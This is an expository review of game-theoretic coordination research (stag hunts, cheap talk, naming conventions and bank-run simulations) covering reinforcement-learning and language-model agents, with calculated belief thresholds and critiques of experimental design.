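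The learners played this game on a small grid, where they had to pick up a stag or a hare before meeting. Teams with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse teams hunted hare and earned about 20. Hares were closer to the starting points than stags, which gave learners another reason to prefer them. Gonzales and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

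They then tested what happened when a partner sometimes ignored its training and repeated a fixed move. Hare hunters kept most of their earnings, while stag hunters lost a much larger share. But a team that starts at 60 would have to lose more than two-thirds of its earnings to do worse than a team that starts at 20 and loses nothing. The result shows that hare hunters depend less on their partners, but not that they earn more.

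Results were more encouraging in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Risk aversion had little effect on how well agents did with their training partners. When the partner repeated a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward, while less risk-averse agents kept under 40%. Paired with strangers trained by an older method, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup they deliver, so this gap must come from smaller rewards for steps such as picking up a plate, and it doesn't show that the pairs delivered more soup.

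In the older method, the agents compute a Nash equilibrium from estimated payoffs at every step, so small errors in the estimates can have large effects. Gonzales and colleagues give the example of a game where both agents get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. If the method picks the better equilibrium, its choice flips as soon as the estimate of α crosses 1. The risk-averse method also allows for some randomness in the agents' choices, and its solution changes gradually as the estimates change.

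Risk aversion can also make agents contribute more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give the example of a task that is worth 1 to each of two agents if at least one of them works on it. Working reduces an agent's own payoff by 0.4. Unlike in a stag hunt, one worker is enough, and in each of the two pure-strategy equilibria one agent works while the other free-rides. Working is the safe action because it guarantees 0.6. A risk-neutral agent should stay idle only if it is at least 60% sure that its partner will work, and risk aversion of a = 1 raises that threshold to 71%. In both games, risk aversion favors the action whose payoff depends less on the partner, which is hare in the stag hunt and work in this one.

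In another of their examples, two robots push an object toward a target, and each bears its own cost of effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, although both would be better off if each supplied two-fifths. Moderate risk aversion brings them to that level, and stronger risk aversion makes them supply too much.

Qu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simplified kitchen where agents were penalized for moving. Under standard training, one agent always ended up doing most of the work while the other avoided moving. These pairs did well, but when two idle agents from different pairs were put together, they did badly. With enough risk aversion, both agents contributed, and they scored higher with both new partners and their training partners. In a game of tag, however, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse in training, although they did better with new partners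 and against a new runner.

They also trained pairs of small language models to solve school math problems by exchanging answers over three rounds. In all six combinations of different-sized models that had not trained together, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models solved. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%, and most of the others were between two and four percentage points.

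### Accidents and intentions

Even an agent that sees its partner's action clearly may misread the partner's intention, because the action may have been a mistake. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each intended action had a fixed chance of turning into its opposite. One kind of learner treated every action as intended, while the other estimated what its partner had meant to do.

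Suppose the error rate is 10% and an agent sees its partner defect. From that round alone, it should conclude that the defection was probably an accident only if it was already more than 90% sure that its partner meant to cooperate. In general, its prior confidence must be greater than one minus the error rate.

Inferring intentions helped at every error rate against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies its partner's last move, though the advantage nearly disappeared at an error rate of 25%. The benefit was less reliable when both agents inferred intentions. They cooperated more than the simpler learners at an error rate of 5%, but their rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25% when the error rate rose from 10% to 15%.

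The agents still recognized accidents nearly as well as before. At an error rate of 10%, they had learned that a partner's intention to cooperate lasted from one round to the next 91% of the time, which gave it a 61% chance of lasting through their five-round planning period. At an error rate of 15%, these figures fell to 76% and 26%. Each agent therefore had good reason to expect a hostile partner, and its retaliation gave its partner good reason to expect hostility too.

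The comparison also favors the agents that inferred intentions, because Mahadew and Shock gave them the true error rate. The simpler learners didn't get it, although Mahadew and Shock argue that those learners could not have used it without some way to represent intentions.

In the stag hunt, the two kinds of learner performed similarly. Mahadew and Shock's explanation is that nobody can gain by exploiting a partner who hunts stag, so it matters less whether a failure to cooperate was deliberate.

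Errors can still make joint action harder in a stag hunt, even when both agents understand each other's intentions perfectly. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 from earlier sections, hunting stag is worthwhile only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the partner will actually do the same. If 10% of intended actions go wrong, the partner must intend to hunt stag with a probability of at least 71%. This minimum rises to about 78% at an error rate of 20%, and to 100% at an error rate of one-third.

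## Language-model agents choosing between a safe and a joint action

Reinforcement learners have to discover the payoffs of a stag hunt by playing it. Language-model agents can usually read the payoffs in their instructions, so they are mainly unsure of what the other agents will do.

Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 report enough about the payoffs to calculate a belief threshold. In the first two, four players hunt a stag that escapes unless all four take part. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compared play with and without one-word messages, and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added lying agents and hid some of the messages. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) used ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a hunt that also required every player,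 and varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) required only three stag hunters out of five, but falsified some of the agents' reports. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), two agents choose between doing their own work and paying for information that only their partner can use.

The payoff column gives the payoff for a successful joint action, then for the safe action, then for a failed joint action.

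| Experiment | Players | Payoffs | What agents could see | Belief threshold | How often agents chose the joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 4, all needed | 10 / 3 / 0 | All past actions | 67% | 0% with four different models, 52% with two pairs |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, messages | 4, all needed | 10 / 3 / 0 | All past actions, one word from each player | 67% | 97% with four different models, 100% with two pairs |
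| El Mir and colleagues, no lying agents | 4, all needed | 10 / 3 / 0 | All past actions, one word from each player | 67% | 89% |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10, all needed | 20 / 12 / 0 | How many hunted hare last round, past actions of some others | 94% | Not reported (groups earned 81% of the maximum with no individual actions visible, 94% with all visible) |
| Malenfant | 2, both needed | 0.55 / 0.50 or 0.35 / −0.10 | Own task, but not the partner's choice | 90% | 0.1% to 100%, depending on the model |
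| Liu and colleagues | 5, three needed | 4 / 2 / 0 | Reported actions, some of them false | 39% | At least three agents did in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent, and in 78% with four |

The thresholds hold if each of the other players independently chooses the joint action with the same probability p. In the four-player hunt, choosing stag yields 10 with probability p³, so it is worthwhile when 10p³ is at least 3, or p is at least 0.67. In the ten-player hunt, 20p⁹ must be at least 12, so p must be at least 0.94.

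Copies of one model that read the same instructions probably don't choose independently. An agent in the ten-player hunt that expects the other nine to act alike needs to be only 60% sure that they will hunt stag. This may help explain why Ilami and Heydari's groups did well despite having the highest threshold in the table. By their measure, which discounts later rounds, ten agents would have earned 2,566 by always hunting stag and 1,540 by always hunting hare. The actual groups averaged 2,082 when they saw nobody's individual actions and 2,408 when they saw everybody's, but scores showed no significant trend as more actions became visible. Even without seeing individual actions, the agents learned after each round how many had hunted hare. They had also read in their instructions that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag.

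### Copies of one model, and models from different companies

Agents can sometimes coordinate without history or messages. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play various games once each. They told each copy that the other ran the same model, and each then gave a probability for every action. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means it reached the best joint outcome.

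In stag hunts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1, and two much smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored roughly 0.7 to 0.9. For comparison, two agents that each hunted stag 92% of the time in the running stag hunt (with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0) would score 0.8. The best outcome in a stag hunt is itself a Nash equilibrium, so a high score means that the copies chose the better equilibrium, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe scores above zero as beating Nash.

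Several small models scored below −0.5 in games where the two copies had to choose different actions. This fits Sinishaw and colleagues' explanation that copies tend to reason their way to the same action, which helps only when matching is the goal. But every model was told that it was playing a copy, so the experiment cannot show whether this information helped.

Coordination was harder for teams. In one game, two teams of two or three agents earned a reward only if enough members of each team chose the right action. With two actions available, the 11 small models scored between 0.06 and 0.59. With three actions, they scored between −0.02 and 0.24. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games because of cost.

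An agent facing another company's model also has to consider how that model's training inclines it to act. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their scores in coordination games were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

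Cooperation rates also changed between model generations. They fell in OpenAI's Mini models, from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 39% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models, from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. The largest decline Affonso reports, from 50% to 1.5%, is between a Mini model and a smaller Nano model, so it mixes the effects of size and generation. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

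A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may still hunt stag, so these rates don't measure the share of stag hunters. But they suggest that an agent has little basis for a fixed estimate of how many strangers are competitive. An update to a popular model could raise the share of competitive partners above the one-third limit for hunting stag in the running example, and agents that meet the updated model would not be told.

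### Paying for information that helps a partner

In Malenfant's game, each agent has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by querying the case. An agent that queries loses 0.10 and gives up a question of its own worth 0.35, but it can post a warning. Each agent then picks an option in its own case. Picking the best safe option earns 0.15, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

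If warnings are always accurate, and agents choose correctly only when warned, this is a stag hunt in which querying is the joint action. When both agents query, each earns 0.55, and an agent that switched to work would earn 0.05 less. When both work, each earns 0.35, and an agent that switched to querying would earn 0.45 less. An agent therefore does better by querying only if it believes the other will query with a probability above 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

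The query rate was 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for Claude Opus 4.8, 51% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 27% for Claude Fable 5. The 14 open-weight models ranged from 0.1% to 78%, and an agent acting at random queried 56% of the time. Some models, including Muse and Fable, often failed to answer in the required format, so a low rate doesn't always reflect a cautious choice.

A reluctance to lower its own payoff does not seem to explain Fable's low query rate. In a separate test, Malenfant scripted the partner to always query and varied the model's share of the team reward. Fable queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it answered all the questions about those payoffs correctly. Doubt about the partner could explain why Fable queried so much less in the full game, but the longer task and the formatting errors could also explain it.

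Malenfant also raised the price of a query. Above 0.15, an agent does better to work even if it is certain that its partner will query. Two agents that both query still earn more than two that both work until the price reaches 0.30. Sol queried 99% of the time at a price of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, so its choices followed the better joint plan more closely than the best reply to a partner. Van Damme and Carlsson thought the case for payoff dominance comes close to assuming this kind of collective rationality. It worked well for Sol with another copy of itself, but a partner that maximized its own payoff could have exploited it.

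A team can also succeed without anyone taking the joint action. After Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse's prompts, Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100% and its query rate fell to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games was always the one that looked most valuable, and the new prompts led agents to pick the second most valuable. When Malenfant made the least valuable option unsafe, team success with these prompts fell to zero.

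### What a promise is worth

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each player announced one word to the group before choosing an action. Economists call such free, non-binding messages cheap talk. With these messages, the rate of hunting stag rose from 0% to 97% in groups of four different models, and from 52% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs of related models. Madmoun and Lahlou saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and o1-preview.

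Aumann's objection gives a reason to doubt that promises should work so well. In the running stag hunt example, even an agent that plans to hunt hare wants its partner to hunt stag, so it gains by falsely promising to hunt stag. Suppose that 60% of agents plan to hunt stag and the rest plan to hunt hare. If all of them promise stag, a listener still puts the chance that its partner will hunt stag at 60%. That is below the two-thirds it needs, so it hunts hare. If half of the hare hunters didn't lie, a promise would raise the listener's estimate to 75%, and stag would be the better choice.

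The economist Joseph Farrell was more optimistic about cheap talk. If an agent promises to hunt stag and expects its partner to believe the promise, it does best to keep it, since it gets 4 for hunting stag and only 3 for hunting hare. Farrell's argument is stronger when agents decide what to do after they speak, and Aumann's objection is stronger when they decide beforehand. Madmoun and Lahlou's models chose their actions after reading everyone's words, which favors Farrell's view.

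The payoffs in that experiment also avoid Aumann's objection. As in Cooper's stag hunts with people, a hare hunter gets the same amount whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. A small change, such as giving hare hunters 4 when all the others hunt stag, would be enough to test promises from agents that benefit from lying. Under Malenfant's payoffs, a working agent does benefit if its partner queries, getting 0.50 instead of 0.35, but those agents send warnings after choosing rather than promises beforehand.

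Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game comes closer to a test. Four players could contribute tokens to a pot and then pay to punish each other. When the game multiplied the pot by 1.6, each token returned only 0.4 to its contributor, so a player who promised to contribute had a reason to break the promise. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128. They found that agents who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, each token returned its full value to its contributor, so players had no reason to break a promise, and messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

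Some of the improvement in the stag hunt may also come from the instructions. Madmoun and Lahlou asked agents in the message condition to send a word that would help them coordinate. Agents without messages received no such request, and their prompt mentioned the risk of coordination failure. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same encouragement and let only one group read the words sent.

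### Partners that lie

El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four players with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, so the stag hunt could never succeed. The other players would each have earned 3 per round by hunting hare, but they averaged 1.5. The share of them who hunted stag was 98% in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth, although every player could see who had hunted hare.

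Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to stag at least once. In the two-player version, Qwen did not switch permanently in any of 11 trials, even though its partner hunted hare in every round. In one four-player trial, after four failed hunts, Qwen took the group's repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

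GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had lied. It later switched permanently in every four-player trial but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players, so a model's reaction to betrayal can vary with group size.

El Mir and colleagues also tried a program that announced "stag" every time but hunted hare only half the time. The honest players hunted stag 97% of the time in the first round but only 48% by the fifth, earning an average of 2.37. If all three had kept hunting stag, which lowered their earnings against a constant liar, the hunt would have succeeded half the time and earned them an average of 5 per round. An honest player should keep hunting stag if it is at least 77% sure that each of the other two honest players will.

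Telling these cases apart takes more than detecting a lie. After one betrayal, an agent cannot know whether the liar will ever hunt stag, and it must also predict how the other two honest agents will react. Even if it forgives the liar, it should hunt hare if it expects those two to stop hunting stag.

### Hidden messages

In another set of trials, nobody lied, but El Mir and colleagues limited whose messages each player could read. In a ring, each player read messages from two neighbors. In a star, a central player read everyone's messages, and the other three read only the central player's. El Mir and colleagues told some groups about these limits but not others. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

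| Messages visible | Agents told what they could see | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that coordination fails because agents worry about hidden information, not because they lack it. However, the agents that knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and then asked "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other agents weren't asked this question, and El Mir and colleagues had removed the number of players from those agents' instructions, so an agent that saw two other messages could easily assume that the group had only three members.

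In the top row, every player could read every message, but success rates were 70% with one wording and 100% with the other, which suggests how much the wording mattered. Comparisons within a column are cleaner because the agents shared the same wording. Among agents that knew what they could see, hiding one message from each player reduced success from 70% to 5%, a drop too large to attribute to the wording.

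The reaction is also larger than the payoffs justify. Each agent in the ring could read two of the other three agents' messages. If it fully trusted those two, it would need only a 30% chance that the third would hunt stag. In the star, an outer agent that trusted the central one would need each of the two unseen agents to hunt stag with a probability of about 55%. The agents may also have doubted the messages they could see, or expected others to react badly to the missing ones. Agents in the ring chose hare 65% of the time, so by then such doubts were justified.

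### False reports that also change the action

Liu and colleagues had five copies of a model act in turn. Each agent saw the actions reported earlier in that round and in previous rounds. For some agents, the simulator secretly changed stag to hare, or hare to stag, had the model write a justification for the false report, and carried out the reversed action. In the example of the two buyers, a company's agent would order a shared container, but the system would announce and place a small separate order.

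The hunt succeeded if at least three of the five actions were stag. Liu and colleagues calculated the success rate from both the agents' original choices and the actions that the simulator executed. As the share of corrupted agents rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate fell from 97% to 78% by original choices and from 97% to 12% by executed actions.

Most of this gap follows arithmetically from the simulator's reversals. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt succeeds when the simulator reverses two of their choices, leaving three stag hunters, but fails when it reverses three, leaving only two. An observer who saw only the final actions in the failed hunt would wrongly conclude that the agents had lost confidence in each other, even though all of them wanted to cooperate.

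The agents responded to the reports. An honest agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare reports. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of misinformation, because the false reports always came with reversed actions. Isolating it would require a version with false reports but unchanged actions. Liu and colleagues also had no five-player trials without corruption for comparison.

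Their game is more favorable to stag than they suggest. They describe everyone hunting hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium. A successful stag hunter gets 4 and a hare hunter always gets 2, so an agent should hunt stag if there is at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other four will join it. If each joins independently with probability p, this requires

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³ ≥ 0.5,

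or p of at least about 0.39. When each of the others is equally likely to choose either action, the chance of success is 11/16. Stag is then worth 2.75 on average and hare 2, so stag is the best reply. It is also the better choice under Morris and Shin's rule of treating every number of joiners as equally likely, which makes stag worth 2.4. Hare would be the best reply to even odds in this group if the hunt needed four or five players.

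Liu and colleagues instructed the agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so even an agent that expected the hunt to fail had some reason to choose stag. The high rate of stag choices is therefore weak evidence that language models can overcome a preference for safety.

### Conventions in populations of language models

In a naming game, unlike a stag hunt, no convention is better than another, as with the meaning of the light in the cat-and-dog game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired random agents from a group of 24 copies of a model. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five encounters but didn't know that the rest of the group existed.

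With each of the four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the models and longer for Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others.

These preferences could emerge even when individual agents started with none. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 first chose M 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a match, agents nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had played M and then Q, while their partners played Q and then M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this gave M an advantage that grew as agents met others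 who already favored it.

A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have missed this bias. An analysis of the payoffs would not have predicted it either, because neither letter was payoff-dominant or risk-dominant.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The share also depended on the letters, because replacing a weak convention with a strong one was easier than the reverse. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25%.

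In the group of 48 Llama 3 agents, 2% is a single agent. That result isn't directly comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters instead of five and played in a larger group. Still, it shows that one outsider can easily overturn a convention that looks completely settled.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may have learned about such games from their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, it recognized a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence. On this view, the agents may be reproducing a known result, and it is trivial that an agent picks the same word again after a match.

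In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond that the models misidentified the game. Every model they asked described it as a game against one partner, not a population. If agents had permanently kept the first letter that worked, as would make sense with a single partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. They also argue that a memorized result cannot explain why committed agents overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes switch on their own.

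The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a memorized script for the whole population. They may still have learned from their training data to repeat successes and switch after failures. Simple programs with similar rules also reach agreement in naming games, so convergence doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. The collective biases are harder to attribute to prior knowledge of the game, because the theory of naming games gives no reason to favor M over Q.

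## Runs and failed funding among language-model agents

In the stag hunts described so far, a successful joint hunt gives the same reward in round five as in round one, however many agents have given up in between. With bank deposits, early withdrawals can leave less for everyone who stays. A bank keeps a little cash and invests the rest in assets that pay off later, so if depositors withdraw more than the cash, the bank has to sell assets early at a discount. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023, and the bank collapsed.

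Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a simulation called FRAIL that puts language-model agents in this position. Its bank has 15 depositors with a total of 15 units of deposits. It holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of assets, which return 1.131 each at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Depositors get back 1 per unit if they withdraw, or 1.114 if they stay to the end and the bank survives.

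Once the cash has run out, each withdrawal reduces the bank's margin, because the bank sells assets that would have been worth 1.33 to reduce what it owes by only 1.114. If the deposits are equal, it can still pay the remaining depositors in full after eight withdrawals, but the ninth makes it insolvent. The simulation then sells the remaining assets and divides the money among those who stayed, who get about 0.82 each if nine have left and 0.73 if eleven have. A larger run therefore raises the confidence a depositor needs in order to stay. A depositor who expects a failure to involve nine withdrawals should stay only if it is at least 61% sure that the bank will survive, and one who expects eleven needs to be 70% sure.

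In FRAIL, everyone staying and everyone leaving can both be equilibria, as Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed for a similar bank in 1983. The depositors know all the payoffs, so their problem is strategic uncertainty: they don't know what the others will do. They see the bank's accounts as they stood at the end of the previous round, but they cannot see what any other depositor did, send messages, or tell how many rounds remain.

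### Three funding problems

Fu and colleagues also simulated two other funding problems. In debt rollover, a borrower has eight creditors, and two of the debts first come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose debt is due can demand payment or extend the loan for another round. The borrower's first assets mature in round 4, so to pay anyone before then, it must sell assets at 70% of their value.

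In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. If the project launches, each backer gets 1.15. Money left in the bank earns 3% a round and pledged money earns nothing, but backers get their pledges back if the project hasn't launched after nine rounds.

Seven models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, MiniMax-M3, and small versions of GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek. In each episode, a single model played every role, and each model played five episodes of each problem. When the agents could not make commitments, 77% of the banks failed, 83% of the borrowers defaulted, and 23% of the crowdfunding projects never launched.

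The gap between crowdfunding and the other two problems arises because cautious choices deplete the shared resources only in the other two. A backer that waits leaves the pool unchanged and can still pledge in the next round. The average pool held only 6.3 of the 14 units after the first round, yet most projects launched, typically in the third or fourth. A depositor that leaves permanently weakens the bank. The borrower is even more fragile, since the simulation's rules make it insolvent if both of the first two creditors demand payment in round 1. Of the 29 defaults, 26 came before the borrower's first assets matured.

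No model was consistently cautious. DeepSeek's banks survived all five episodes, but its borrowers defaulted in all five. Claude Sonnet 5 lost all five banks and saved three of the five borrowers. It never launched a crowdfunding project, and its five failures were among the eight recorded across all models. A developer who tested either model on only one of these problems would have misjudged how it performed on the others.

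### Promises that bind

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make commitments. Unlike the one-word promises in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, the simulation enforced these. They tried three kinds:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or founder offers chosen agents a payment for promising to keep their money in. An agent that accepts is bound at once and cannot leave before the agreed date. It receives the payment only if the funding succeeds. Everyone can see the total promised, and the party making the offers may also reveal individual deals.
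- **Central agreements.** The bank, borrower or founder asks for promises but pays nothing. Signing is binding, but an agent can leave after giving a round's notice. Signers see how much money the agreement covers. The party that proposed it decides whether to show that figure to anyone else.
- **Participant-led coalitions.** Depositors, creditors or backers join a group of their own, and joining is binding. Members see who belongs, how much each has at stake and who has asked to leave. Outsiders learn the total only if a majority of members votes to publish it. In the bank run, leaving takes three rounds, and an agent that has left cannot rejoin.

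All three have real counterparts. American banks use promotions to keep deposits, debtors and their creditors make standstill agreements, and coalitions of banks support each other through a clearinghouse.

Each failure rate below covers 35 episodes.

| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Central agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
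| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Fu and colleagues rank the methods by the agents' total payoff, which was highest with coalitions in bank runs and crowdfunding and with central agreements in debt rollover. Paid commitments never ranked first, although they led to the most project launches. Claude Sonnet 5 launched all five of its projects when the founder could pay and none otherwise. But paid projects launched in round 3.3 on average, no earlier than projects without commitments. Coalitions launched theirs in round 1.3 on average and left less money idle.

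Payments were of limited help to the bank because it has to fund them from the same thin margin. If seven depositors commit for the whole game without payment, only eight can leave, and the bank survives even if all eight do. If the bank promises the seven 0.05 each, it owes another 0.35 and can survive only six withdrawals. The agents playing the bank used paid offers sparingly and secured 8.9 units of deposits on average, compared with 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

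### Why early commitments helped

Episodes succeeded far more often when agents committed funds early. The success rate was 82% when agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, and 37% when they committed 10% or less. The second group includes all the episodes in which commitments were impossible, but the pattern also holds without them. Among bank runs with some form of commitment, the success rate rose from 58% where early commitment was lowest to 91% where it was highest.

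Fu and colleagues think early commitments give the remaining agents confidence. Depositors outside a coalition reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing, but the figure rose toward 53% when no commitments were possible. One Claude depositor that hadn't signed an agreement put its chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the 5.6 units others had committed and the lack of withdrawals.

Confidence isn't the whole explanation, though. About 6.5 units of unpaid commitments, or 43% of deposits, guarantee the bank's survival for as long as they last, whatever the other depositors believe. Coalitions locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round, so much of the benefit could come from the lock itself. Agents that commit early may also be the ones that would have stayed anyway. Separating these explanations would require testing visible commitments that don't bind, or binding commitments that other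 agents can't see.

The commitments also gave agents more recent information. Ordinary accounts arrive a round late, but offers and announcements can reach an agent before it makes that round's decision. Fu and colleagues list a test with equally timely information as future work.

### How much depends on the setup

Fu and colleagues chose payoffs that made both success and failure possible, and a sturdier bank would have failed less often. The 77% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. To see how much their choice of payoffs mattered, they reran the simulation with four of the models under easier and harder conditions.

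The easier bank had more cash and better assets. Under the simulation's rules, it could lose 11 of its 15 depositors and stay solvent, up from eight in the original version. Without commitments, it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes, compared with 19 of 20 for the same four models in the original version. The runs evidently did not depend on one finely balanced set of parameters.

The harder version also gives better evidence about which commitments work in each setting. In the original bank runs, coalitions saved only one more bank than central agreements did. Under harder conditions, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks and central agreements saved six. Central agreements worked better for borrowers, saving 16 of 20, while coalitions saved five.

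The way agents reported their choices may have made runs more likely. In each of up to 12 rounds, depositors gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew their actions at random. A depositor that left could not return. If every depositor reported a constant 7% in the original version, nine or more would leave over the 12 rounds about 55% of the time. At 10%, the bank would fail 90% of the time. An agent could report 10% to express mild unease, without information about how many times the simulation would draw. The reported probabilities later climbed far above 10%, so the agents did come to favor withdrawing, but chance withdrawals may have triggered that change. Their instructions also reminded them that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk. Fu and colleagues have not yet tested a version in which agents directly choose whether to withdraw.

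Results for single models are very uncertain: if a model's bank fails in all five episodes, its true survival rate could still be as high as 43%. Because each episode used copies of one model, FRAIL cannot show whether a mixed group would do better or worse. Different models might be less likely to withdraw at the same moment, but they might also be less likely to rely on each other's commitments. FRAIL also certified every disclosure and blocked any withdrawal that would have broken a promise, whereas real promises can be broken.

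### Depositors who read each other's posts

FRAIL's depositors learn about each other only through the bank's accounts, unless they can make commitments. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) adds a social network. Its language-model depositors represent people, not AI agents that manage people's money. Each depositor sees its bank's true condition, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and recent posts by its contacts, then decides whether to withdraw and may write a post.

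Rajan and Ruaño first compared GPT-4.1 mini with people in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer bank with a lower one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model chose the safer bank more often, and it withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. People's choices changed in the same direction but varied more. The comparison covers only first-round choices in one experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model reacts as people do once a run is under way, which is what matters here.

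The main simulation has three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a smaller regional bank, with 50 depositors each. Trouble at the first bank can reach the second through customers who use both, through posts that spread among each bank's own depositors, and through a direct spillover, in which bad news about one bank raises the perceived risk of the other. Rajan and Ruaño switched these channels on and off and simulated each combination 20 times.

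| Active channels | How often First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Spillover only | 5% |
| Posts only | 5% |
| Shared customers only | 20% |
| Shared customers and posts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Posts raised the failure rate from 20% to 65% when the banks shared customers, through whom panic could spread to the second bank, but made little difference otherwise. Connections between depositors mattered less once the spillover was strong. At a spillover rate of 0.30, which Rajan and Ruaño estimated from Twitter activity, the failure rate rose only from 80% with no connections to 100% with twice the usual number.

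Rajan and Ruaño report a sharp tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, with First Republic usually surviving below it and usually failing above it, but their figures suggest a more gradual change. Depending on the other settings, First Republic failed in 0% to 65% of runs with no spillover, in 35% to 55% at a rate of 0.15, and in 80% to 100% across most settings at 0.30. With the usual number of shared customers and connections, it failed in most runs even with no spillover.

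The language model also contributes less to these results than the paper's title might suggest. Rajan and Ruaño give bank-by-bank results for only one full language-model simulation, which used a single random seed, and replacing the model with a simple formula gave the same tipping point. They instructed the model that depositors are more likely to withdraw when their contacts are worried or when many others have just withdrawn, so they partly built in the contagion. They also scripted the first bank's decline and a rescue of the second to match the events of 2023. The simulation is better evidence about how the channels combine than about how language models behave.

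### Do language models run more than other agents?

Other experiments are more reassuring about language models. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Language-model investors never withdrew when economic conditions were strong, but they coordinated poorly when conditions were middling. Investors that learned by trial and error all withdrew even in strong conditions. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which a learner that loses money by staying invested avoids staying again, and so never discovers that staying is usually profitable.

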